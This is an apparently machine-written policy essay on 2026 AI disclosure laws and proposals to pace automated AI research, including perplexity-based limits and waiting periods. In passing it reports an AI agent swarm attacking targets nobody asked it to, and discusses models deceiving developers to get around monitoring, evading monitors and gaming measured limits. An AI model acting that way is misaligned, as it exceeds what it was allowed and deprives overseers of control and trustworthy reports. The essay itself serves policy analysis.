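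The White House accord of September 2026 doesn't obviously fill the gap. Görgen criticised it for giving no public authority the power to receive reports. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary, and Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that it relies on independent audits and the companies' own controls.

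### What the law requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, came into force in January 2026 and is the most relevant of these laws because it deals directly with internal use. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. It must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

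Whether a summary would mention automated research depends on what counts as a catastrophic risk. The law means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model doing one of the following:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
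- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

A lead doesn't fit this definition, even if it is large enough to start a war. If a frightened rival bombed the leader's data centres, more than 50 people might die, but the rival's missiles would have killed them, not a model doing anything on the list. Concentrated power mostly falls outside the definition too. Executives who used obedient systems to take control of a government would be supervising those systems closely, so the systems wouldn't be acting without oversight or evading control. The definition would apply only if the plan included something on the list, such as help with a biological weapon, and could cause that much death or damage.

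Anthropic's own definition of catastrophic risk is broader than SB 53's and includes the destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic addresses SB 53's definition in a separate compliance document. It could therefore conclude that its lead was a catastrophic risk under its own policy and still have no duty to tell California.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to the Californian law, including in how it defines catastrophic risk. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, who will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. The shorter deadline doesn't help if an acceleration in AI research doesn't count as an incident.

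The European Union defines the danger more broadly. Under its AI Act, a systemic risk can come from a model's effects on public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the act, names four risks that signatories must always assess: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also gives concentration of power as an example of other risks they may need to consider. A lead that threatened to provoke a war could arguably count as a risk to public security, although the code doesn't mention such a lead.

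So far this breadth has had little visible effect. OpenAI's framework, which also serves as its public summary for the European code, covers only the four compulsory risks. The part that comes closest to covering illegitimate power is about manipulation that undermines democratic processes, but a company could gain enormous power without manipulating voters.

The European duties also depend mainly on a model's size, its release or an incident. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass a set amount of training compute, and signatories send the Commission's AI Office a safety report before putting a model on the European market. Serious incidents must be reported within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The act generally doesn't cover models that a company uses only for its own internal processes, so a model that only does research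 may not be subject to any of these duties.

According to Williams and Freund, all three sets of rules build on company frameworks. This may help explain why the laws focus on the same dangers as the frameworks.

### The 2025 recommendation to tell home governments

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a duty that more directly addresses automated research. It recommends that developers "rapidly disclose to their home governments" any potentially catastrophic risk that emerges or grows because of AI-accelerated research, including risks from models in internal use. The paper, written by researchers from American, Chinese and other institutions, reports the conclusions of a two-day workshop with 20 participants.

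Clymer and colleagues set out two thresholds. A company passes the first when giving up AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. Lifland and colleagues expect a company in 2027 to prefer losing all its human researchers to losing its AI ones, which would put it well past the first threshold. At that threshold, Clymer and colleagues want developers to understand how their models are trained and to detect agents that misuse computing power, but they don't yet ask developers to tell a government anything.

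The recommendation to disclose applies to the second, much higher threshold. To reach it, AI agents must be able to improve themselves or other systems quickly, for example within a year, to the point where they could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. They must be able to do this with less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training, and with no more human help than a handful of people with general technical skills could give. The authors accept that AI may never reach this threshold. They also describe both thresholds as aids to communication, not as triggers for action.

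They favor disclosure because governments need time to prepare. Society can better protect itself if officials learn of a dangerous capability well before malicious or irresponsible people obtain it. If such people will have it in nine months and the company tells the government after three, officials have six months to prepare. They suggest testing internal models continuously and interviewing or surveying technical staff. Governments may also need new powers to intervene quickly. Some American proposals from 2026 would grant such powers by letting officials block dangerous training.

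This reasoning doesn't treat the leader's advantage as a danger in itself. The paper acknowledges that the spread of AI can reduce concentration of power, but favors caution when a leaked system could improve itself until it was catastrophic. An American company would tell the US government and a Chinese company would tell the Chinese government, and neither government would learn about the other country's progress.

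### A company that doubles its pace in secret

Suppose a large Californian company finds in December 2026 that automated research has doubled its pace of AI progress, and expects further acceleration. This meets Anthropic's doubling test. The model responsible is used only internally and does what the company asks. Nobody has stolen it, and the company considers its safeguards adequate. The table shows which notices would be due, treating each developer's policy as if this company had adopted it.

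| Instrument | Does a notice fall due? | Who would learn of it | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's version 2.2 (superseded) | Yes | A US government body | No deadline |
| Anthropic's version 3.4 | Yes | The public, possibly with redactions | Within 30 days of the company's finding |
| Google's framework | No, because the company considers the risk mitigated | Nobody | Not applicable |
| OpenAI's framework | No, because there has been no incident | Nobody | Not applicable |
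| SB 53 | A routine summary, which need not mention the acceleration | California's Office of Emergency Services | Usually within three months |
| RAISE Act | No, because it isn't yet in force and there has been no incident | Nobody | Not applicable |
| European code | Probably not, while the model stays off the market | Nobody | Not applicable |
| Clymer and colleagues' recommendation | Only if a potentially catastrophic risk has emerged or grown | The US government | "Rapidly" |

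The only notice the law clearly requires is a summary sent to a state emergency agency, and the company could write it without revealing that anything had changed. California also exempts these summaries from its public records law. Even a candid summary might arrive late, because a company working at double the normal pace would make six months of ordinary progress in the three months before it was due.

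The company would have to tell California within 15 days if the model deceived it to get around monitoring in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk, but no deadline would apply if the model worked perfectly and the executives used it to plan their lobbying. Under this law, the state is therefore more likely to learn about a disobedient system than an obedient one that makes its owners far more powerful.

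Anthropic's real announcement in November came in a prospectus. A company preparing to sell shares has to tell investors about important developments, but a private rival that reached the same point would not have to publish a prospectus.

### The cryptography disclosures of December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI recently told the US government about another kind of secret advantage. In a joint statement on 5 December, they announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said they had "promptly reported" the weaknesses and consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They also said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

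On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) had called for the move to those standards to be sped up immediately, citing private disclosures from AI companies. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that eight technology companies backed the call, and that the NSA and two other government bodies issued a separate statement the same day denying any "immediate and widespread threat". Even cybersecurity experts struggled to work out how serious the problem was. Bitcoin fell sharply and shares in cybersecurity companies soared.

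Telling the government first let officials urge everyone to move to safer standards before the companies revealed anything that would help an attacker. Both companies are now bringing their own switch forward to the first half of 2027. None of the company policies or laws discussed above clearly required them to tell Washington, so their decision to do so is evidence that developers will sometimes go beyond their written duties.

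But for some period, the US government knew about weaknesses in encryption that people in other countries were still using. The NSA both protects American systems and intercepts foreign communications. There is no public evidence that it exploited these weaknesses, but foreign governments can't rule it out. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders can't tell how long this lasted or check that the report was prompt.

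The case also differs from a lead in automated research because most of the advantage from a weakness in encryption disappears once everyone has changed systems. A lead has no equivalent remedy and may keep growing after the company has reported it.

### Whether one government should know first

The argument for notifying governments is that officials can't supervise automated research they don't know about. If a company's executives might misuse a lead, someone outside the company needs to know about it while staff, courts and police can still act. A confidential notice would inform officials without giving competitors useful technical information.

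It would also give the information to people with interests of their own. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead the White House's AI task force. The commission enforces consumer protection and competition law, which is a reasonable basis for supervising a company. An intelligence chief is more likely to see a lead as a national asset. Caputo and colleagues quote the director, Jay Clayton, who called cooperation with the companies "essential to America's commercial leadership and our national security" in a statement about the cryptography disclosures.

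A government that hears about a lead might therefore ask the company to protect it instead of slowing down. It could request exclusive access to the model, and nonplus ranked a partnership between a leading company and a democratic head of government among the two most likely routes to extreme concentration of power. It might also keep the public from finding out about the lead, since Anthropic's policy allows redactions to comply with national security restrictions. A rival state would then have more to fear than it would from the company alone, because the government has an army and could turn the company's research into weapons.

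Sharing the notice more widely would reduce these dangers. If a legislative committee, a regulator and the executive all received it on the same day, no single official could keep it private. The recipients would need to know how fast research was going, how much of it AI was doing and who directed it, but not the company's methods.

There is also a case for making the basic fact public. Suppose a rival government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that an American company has secretly doubled its pace. If the law required a public announcement, and the rival believed that nine companies in ten would comply, it would lower its estimate to about 2 per cent once the deadline passed without an announcement. Confidential notices can't reassure the rival in this way, because it hears nothing whether or not a company has sent one.

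An announcement would alarm the rival, but it should cause less alarm if it comes early. If a leader is three months ahead when its pace doubles and it announces this at once, its lead is still only three months when the rival finds out. If it hides the change for a year, the gap may grow much larger and the rival will discover all of it at once, which is the kind of sudden shift most likely to provoke a preventive attack.

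## The 2026 proposals to pace automated AI research

Between July and December 2026, AI company staff, Anthropic, OpenAI and IFP each proposed a form of pacing, meaning deliberate limits on how fast companies automate AI research or use the results to build stronger systems. Their main concern was keeping people in control of AI. The effect on a lead is mostly a by-product and differs a good deal between proposals. Telling the government that research has sped up, for example, does not stop a company from speeding it up further.

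### The July staff letter

*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July, signed by 1,134 AI company employees, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Willison later gave the number as 1,324, including Amodei, Pachocki and OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" that pacing would need. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that they were asking for preparation, and that nobody was yet asking companies to slow down.

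The signatories argued that society may need more time to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight, but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) made the same point about the companies. On this view, competition is dangerous because it stops people from being careful, and this would be just as true if no competitor were ahead.

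The request was vague, perhaps on purpose. Fortune (2026) suggests that the careful wording may reflect the regulatory climate. Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials had forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. If inspectors could verify how data centres use their chips, the United States and China might either slow down together, leaving China about eight months behind, or hold the leader at a fixed level until the other caught up. The signatories did not choose between these policies.

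### Amodei's three steps and the waiting period

In September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down, both concerning loss of control. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face break-in, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

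The plan had three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, much as some banks host government supervisors.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei thought that even an extra year or two for alignment work could greatly reduce the danger, and that coordinated pacing could provide that time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". The plan is therefore meant to preserve existing leads.

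In November, Amodei proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The speed limit, which bears most directly on automated research, would require a company that has trained a much stronger model to wait before using it to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, contrasts the wait of 60 to 90 days Amodei wants in law with the 14 days Anthropic has adopted for itself.

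The table shows the maximum effect each wait could have if a company does no research on the next generation during the wait. The middle column also assumes that all other work takes no time.

| Wait | Most generations in a year | Delay over six generations |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | 12 weeks |
| 60 days | 6 | 12 months |
| 90 days | 4 | 18 months |

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, optimistically assumes six generations and finds the 14-day offer absurdly small. Häggström compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. By contrast, over six generations the proposed legal wait could provide roughly the year or more that Amodei hoped for. The real delay would be shorter, because older models could keep doing research in the meantime.

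A fixed wait could also stop a self-reinforcing acceleration. In the fast case of Eth and Davidson's model, all the software doublings happen within 81 days. If every doubling needed a new model and a 90-day wait, each doubling would take at least 90 days, however good the AI researchers became.

If the wait applied equally to everyone, a company three months ahead would stay three months ahead, though the gap in progress would be smaller than without the rule because each month would bring less progress. Anthropic's wording might shrink the lead in time as well. Its 14-day wait covers only a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". If a law used that phrase to mean the industry's frontier, a follower that only matched the leader could use its model immediately, and a 90-day wait could erase most of the leader's three-month lead in a single model generation.

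The wait would restrict only one use of the new model. During those 90 days, a company could still sell it, use it to look for software flaws, or have it plan the company's dealings with governments. The wait would therefore do more to prevent a sudden jump in capability than to stop a few executives from exploiting the advantage they already had.

### OpenAI's standards and limits

OpenAI's September papers asked for rules but did not yet propose a limit. In *Research acceleration*, the company called for shared standards for measuring automated research and, according to Kahn, admitted that it did not know how to reach full self-improvement safely. In a separate post the same day, Pachocki called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes his view that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well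 enough to keep scaling at full speed "for much longer". Companies need shared measurements to agree on a limit, though measurements alone would not slow a leader down.

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that developers agree on a limit to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise it only after showing that their safeguards are adequate (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, so their reason is also loss of control.

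A ceiling could still shrink a lead more than any waiting period. Suppose the leader reaches the limit nine months before its rival, and the industry needs 12 months from then to develop the required safeguards. The rival reaches the limit before it rises, so the two are level when it does. If the safeguards take only two months, the leader moves on with a seven-month lead. Slower safety work therefore shrinks the lead more, which gives the leader a good reason to invest in that work but also a reason to declare it finished early.

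### How perplexity works

OpenAI's suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. It applies after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word.

Suppose a test has two tokens, and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. Their product is 1/16, the same as if the model had given each token a probability of 1/4. The model's perplexity is therefore 4, because it was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is 1.39 here and is lower when the model predicts better.

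The table converts the losses listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is standard.

| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
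| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50–51% |

According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI tests its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki argues that the varied methods of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. A measure of prediction might therefore track general ability better than tests of particular skills. Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to pass a certain score until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

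Perplexity has an advantage over computing power, the measure that several laws use. If AI researchers find more efficient methods, a company can build a much stronger model without using more computing power, so a limit on computing power would miss it. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese article, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released this year took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train, many of them far fewer. A better perplexity score would show this progress, whether people or AI systems had made it.

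Knowing which score is dangerous is much harder. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI development, as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki also doesn't know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70. That is a reason to stop before the range, but it also means that developers would largely be guessing where to set the limit.

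### What Anthropic thinks perplexity misses

Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the company's own losses and offered to work on shared measures, but identified three drawbacks. Kaplan says the purpose is to avoid self-improvement without human oversight, which is again a concern about control.

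The first drawback is that the measure ignores reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. According to figures reported in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, the more capable model. Mowshowitz notes that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a limit set just below GPT-4's loss might have allowed nearly three years of rapid progress.

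The second drawback is that a company could easily avoid the limit by worsening its score without weakening its model. If the test consisted of computer code, for example, a company might leave some code out of pretraining and teach the model programming afterwards. The third drawback is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

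Companies also can't compare their scores directly. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of 1/4. One treats the word as a single token and has a loss of 1.39. The other splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, so its loss is 0.69 per token. The models predict the word equally well, but the second looks far closer to the limit. Measuring loss per character would correct for this. The companies would still need to use the same test, which an outside body would have to keep secret from all of them.

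These problems determine whether a ceiling narrows a lead. A limit on pretraining would hold back a company ahead in pretraining but not one ahead in reinforcement learning, so it might change who leads without making the lead smaller. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes Anthropic's further point that companies could use the time at the limit to find better training methods. If the leader's automated research continued at five times the ordinary pace for nine months, it might accumulate 45 months of ordinary progress in methods, some of it untested at full scale. When the limit rose, the leader could use all of that progress in one training run, producing the kind of jump that might frighten a rival.

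Kaplan would also track a model's abilities after all its training, its skill at evading monitors, and how much AI speeds up AI research. This last measure would reveal the accumulating methods. OpenAI hasn't ruled out such additions, since Pachocki proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". The companies therefore disagree less about whether to have limits than about whether to rely mostly on one number. They differ more sharply over who checks the numbers. The Rupture Brief observes that neither OpenAI essay proposes outside verification, whereas Kaplan suggests embedding evaluators in the companies.

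### Moving resources away from automated research

IFP proposes pacing particular research activities rather than overall progress. The government or another body would identify the kinds of automated research likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. Once a company passed a threshold, incentives would encourage it to move staff and computing power either to spreading AI's benefits, by serving more customers and building new applications, or to making further automation safer, through alignment research or better defences for society. IFP expects that paced research could still be much faster than today's.

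Suppose a company is three months ahead of its rival and automated research has made it five times faster. Under the rule, it moves half of its research chips to serving customers, and its pace falls in proportion, to 2.5 times normal. If the rival automates three months later, the gap will still have grown, but to 3 + 1.5 × 3 = 7.5 months of ordinary progress instead of 15.

The effect also depends on where the resources go. Selling the newest model would narrow the gap between the AI available to the company and the AI available to the public. Selling more of an older model would not, and the revenue could pay for chips that later widen the lead. Money spent on alignment would make the company's AI workforce more trustworthy, and IFP hopes this would allow automated research to continue. If it did, the leader would resume the acceleration it had paused.

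IFP proposes its scheme partly because it is concerned about loss of control and a leading company's power, but it also wants the United States to extend its lead over China. Spreading a leading company's best methods among its American competitors would reduce that company's lead, but if the methods leaked abroad, it might also reduce the country's lead.

### Regulatory capture and antitrust

The proposals have had a mixed reception. Altman and Elon Musk supported Amodei's September call, but *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes an unfavorable response to the November plan outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called that plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026), a charge that a leading company is asking for rules it can afford to follow but its smaller competitors can't.

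Karpf (2026), who wants more regulation, raises a related objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* Karpf agrees that commercial incentives encourage a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed a way to slow it. A company in the lead might prefer rules that keep it there, even if its concern is sincere.

Amodei can answer that the November plan asks Congress to make the rules, and that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead. The charge is also stronger against some rules than others. Audits and embedded evaluators would be a heavier burden for a new company with 50 employees than for Anthropic. The waiting period would mostly restrict companies that had just built a much stronger model, so it is an odd choice for a company seeking only to protect its position. IFP tries to preempt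 the objection by opposing measures that systematically disadvantage cautious companies or create an agency that officials are likely to misuse.

Companies that agree to slow down also risk breaking competition law, because an agreement to delay better products can harm customers just as an agreement to raise prices can. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. The Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports their claim that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to such an agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's questions for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed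 a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

The objection applies mainly to private agreements, so it is a bigger problem for OpenAI's common limits than for a waiting period that Congress imposes on everyone. Companies could adopt limits separately, as Kaplan understands Pachocki to be proposing. But competitors would have little reason to trust limits that a company chose for itself and could abandon on its own.

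### Verification and China

No American law can make a Chinese company wait 90 days. The staff letter acknowledges that the tools for pacing the whole industry don't yet exist, and Amodei admits that an authoritarian government's compliance would be hard to verify. McCandlish's disclosure makes verification look even harder, because inspectors who watched only for enormous training runs could miss a leading model. Evaluators inside a company could see much more, but a government that suspected its rival of cheating probably wouldn't trust evaluators the rival had chosen.

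IFP responds that work on the tools should start now. It proposes a consortium of government and industry, prizes for verification methods, a data centre designed so that outsiders can verify everything it does, and intelligence work that doesn't require the other side's cooperation. None of these steps commits the United States to slowing down. Amodei also welcomes a new hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, though it won't reveal unusually good progress in research.

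Others, including some who propose pacing AI, think it is safer for their own country to lead. Amodei rejects a general pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and wants to keep export controls on chips while negotiating. People who hold this view worry that a democracy that slows down alone may leave decisions about AI to a government that cares less about safety or freedom.

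China could reasonably object that this asks it to slow down while accepting a permanent disadvantage. But a fixed lead may alarm China less than a growing one. In the preventive war model, the danger comes from a fast decline in relative power, so a verified agreement that kept the gap at eight months could remove much of China's reason to act now. The agreement would have to limit the gap in progress as well as the calendar lead, and China would have to believe that the United States wouldn't resume the race once it had better safeguards.

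Without such an agreement, the American lead limits how long American companies can slow down and still stay ahead. Six waits of 60 days could delay them by up to 12 months, which would turn an eight-month American lead into a four-month Chinese lead if Chinese developers kept their current pace. Amodei's extra year or two therefore requires either China's cooperation or export controls that make the lead considerably longer, and the controls may make China less willing to cooperate.
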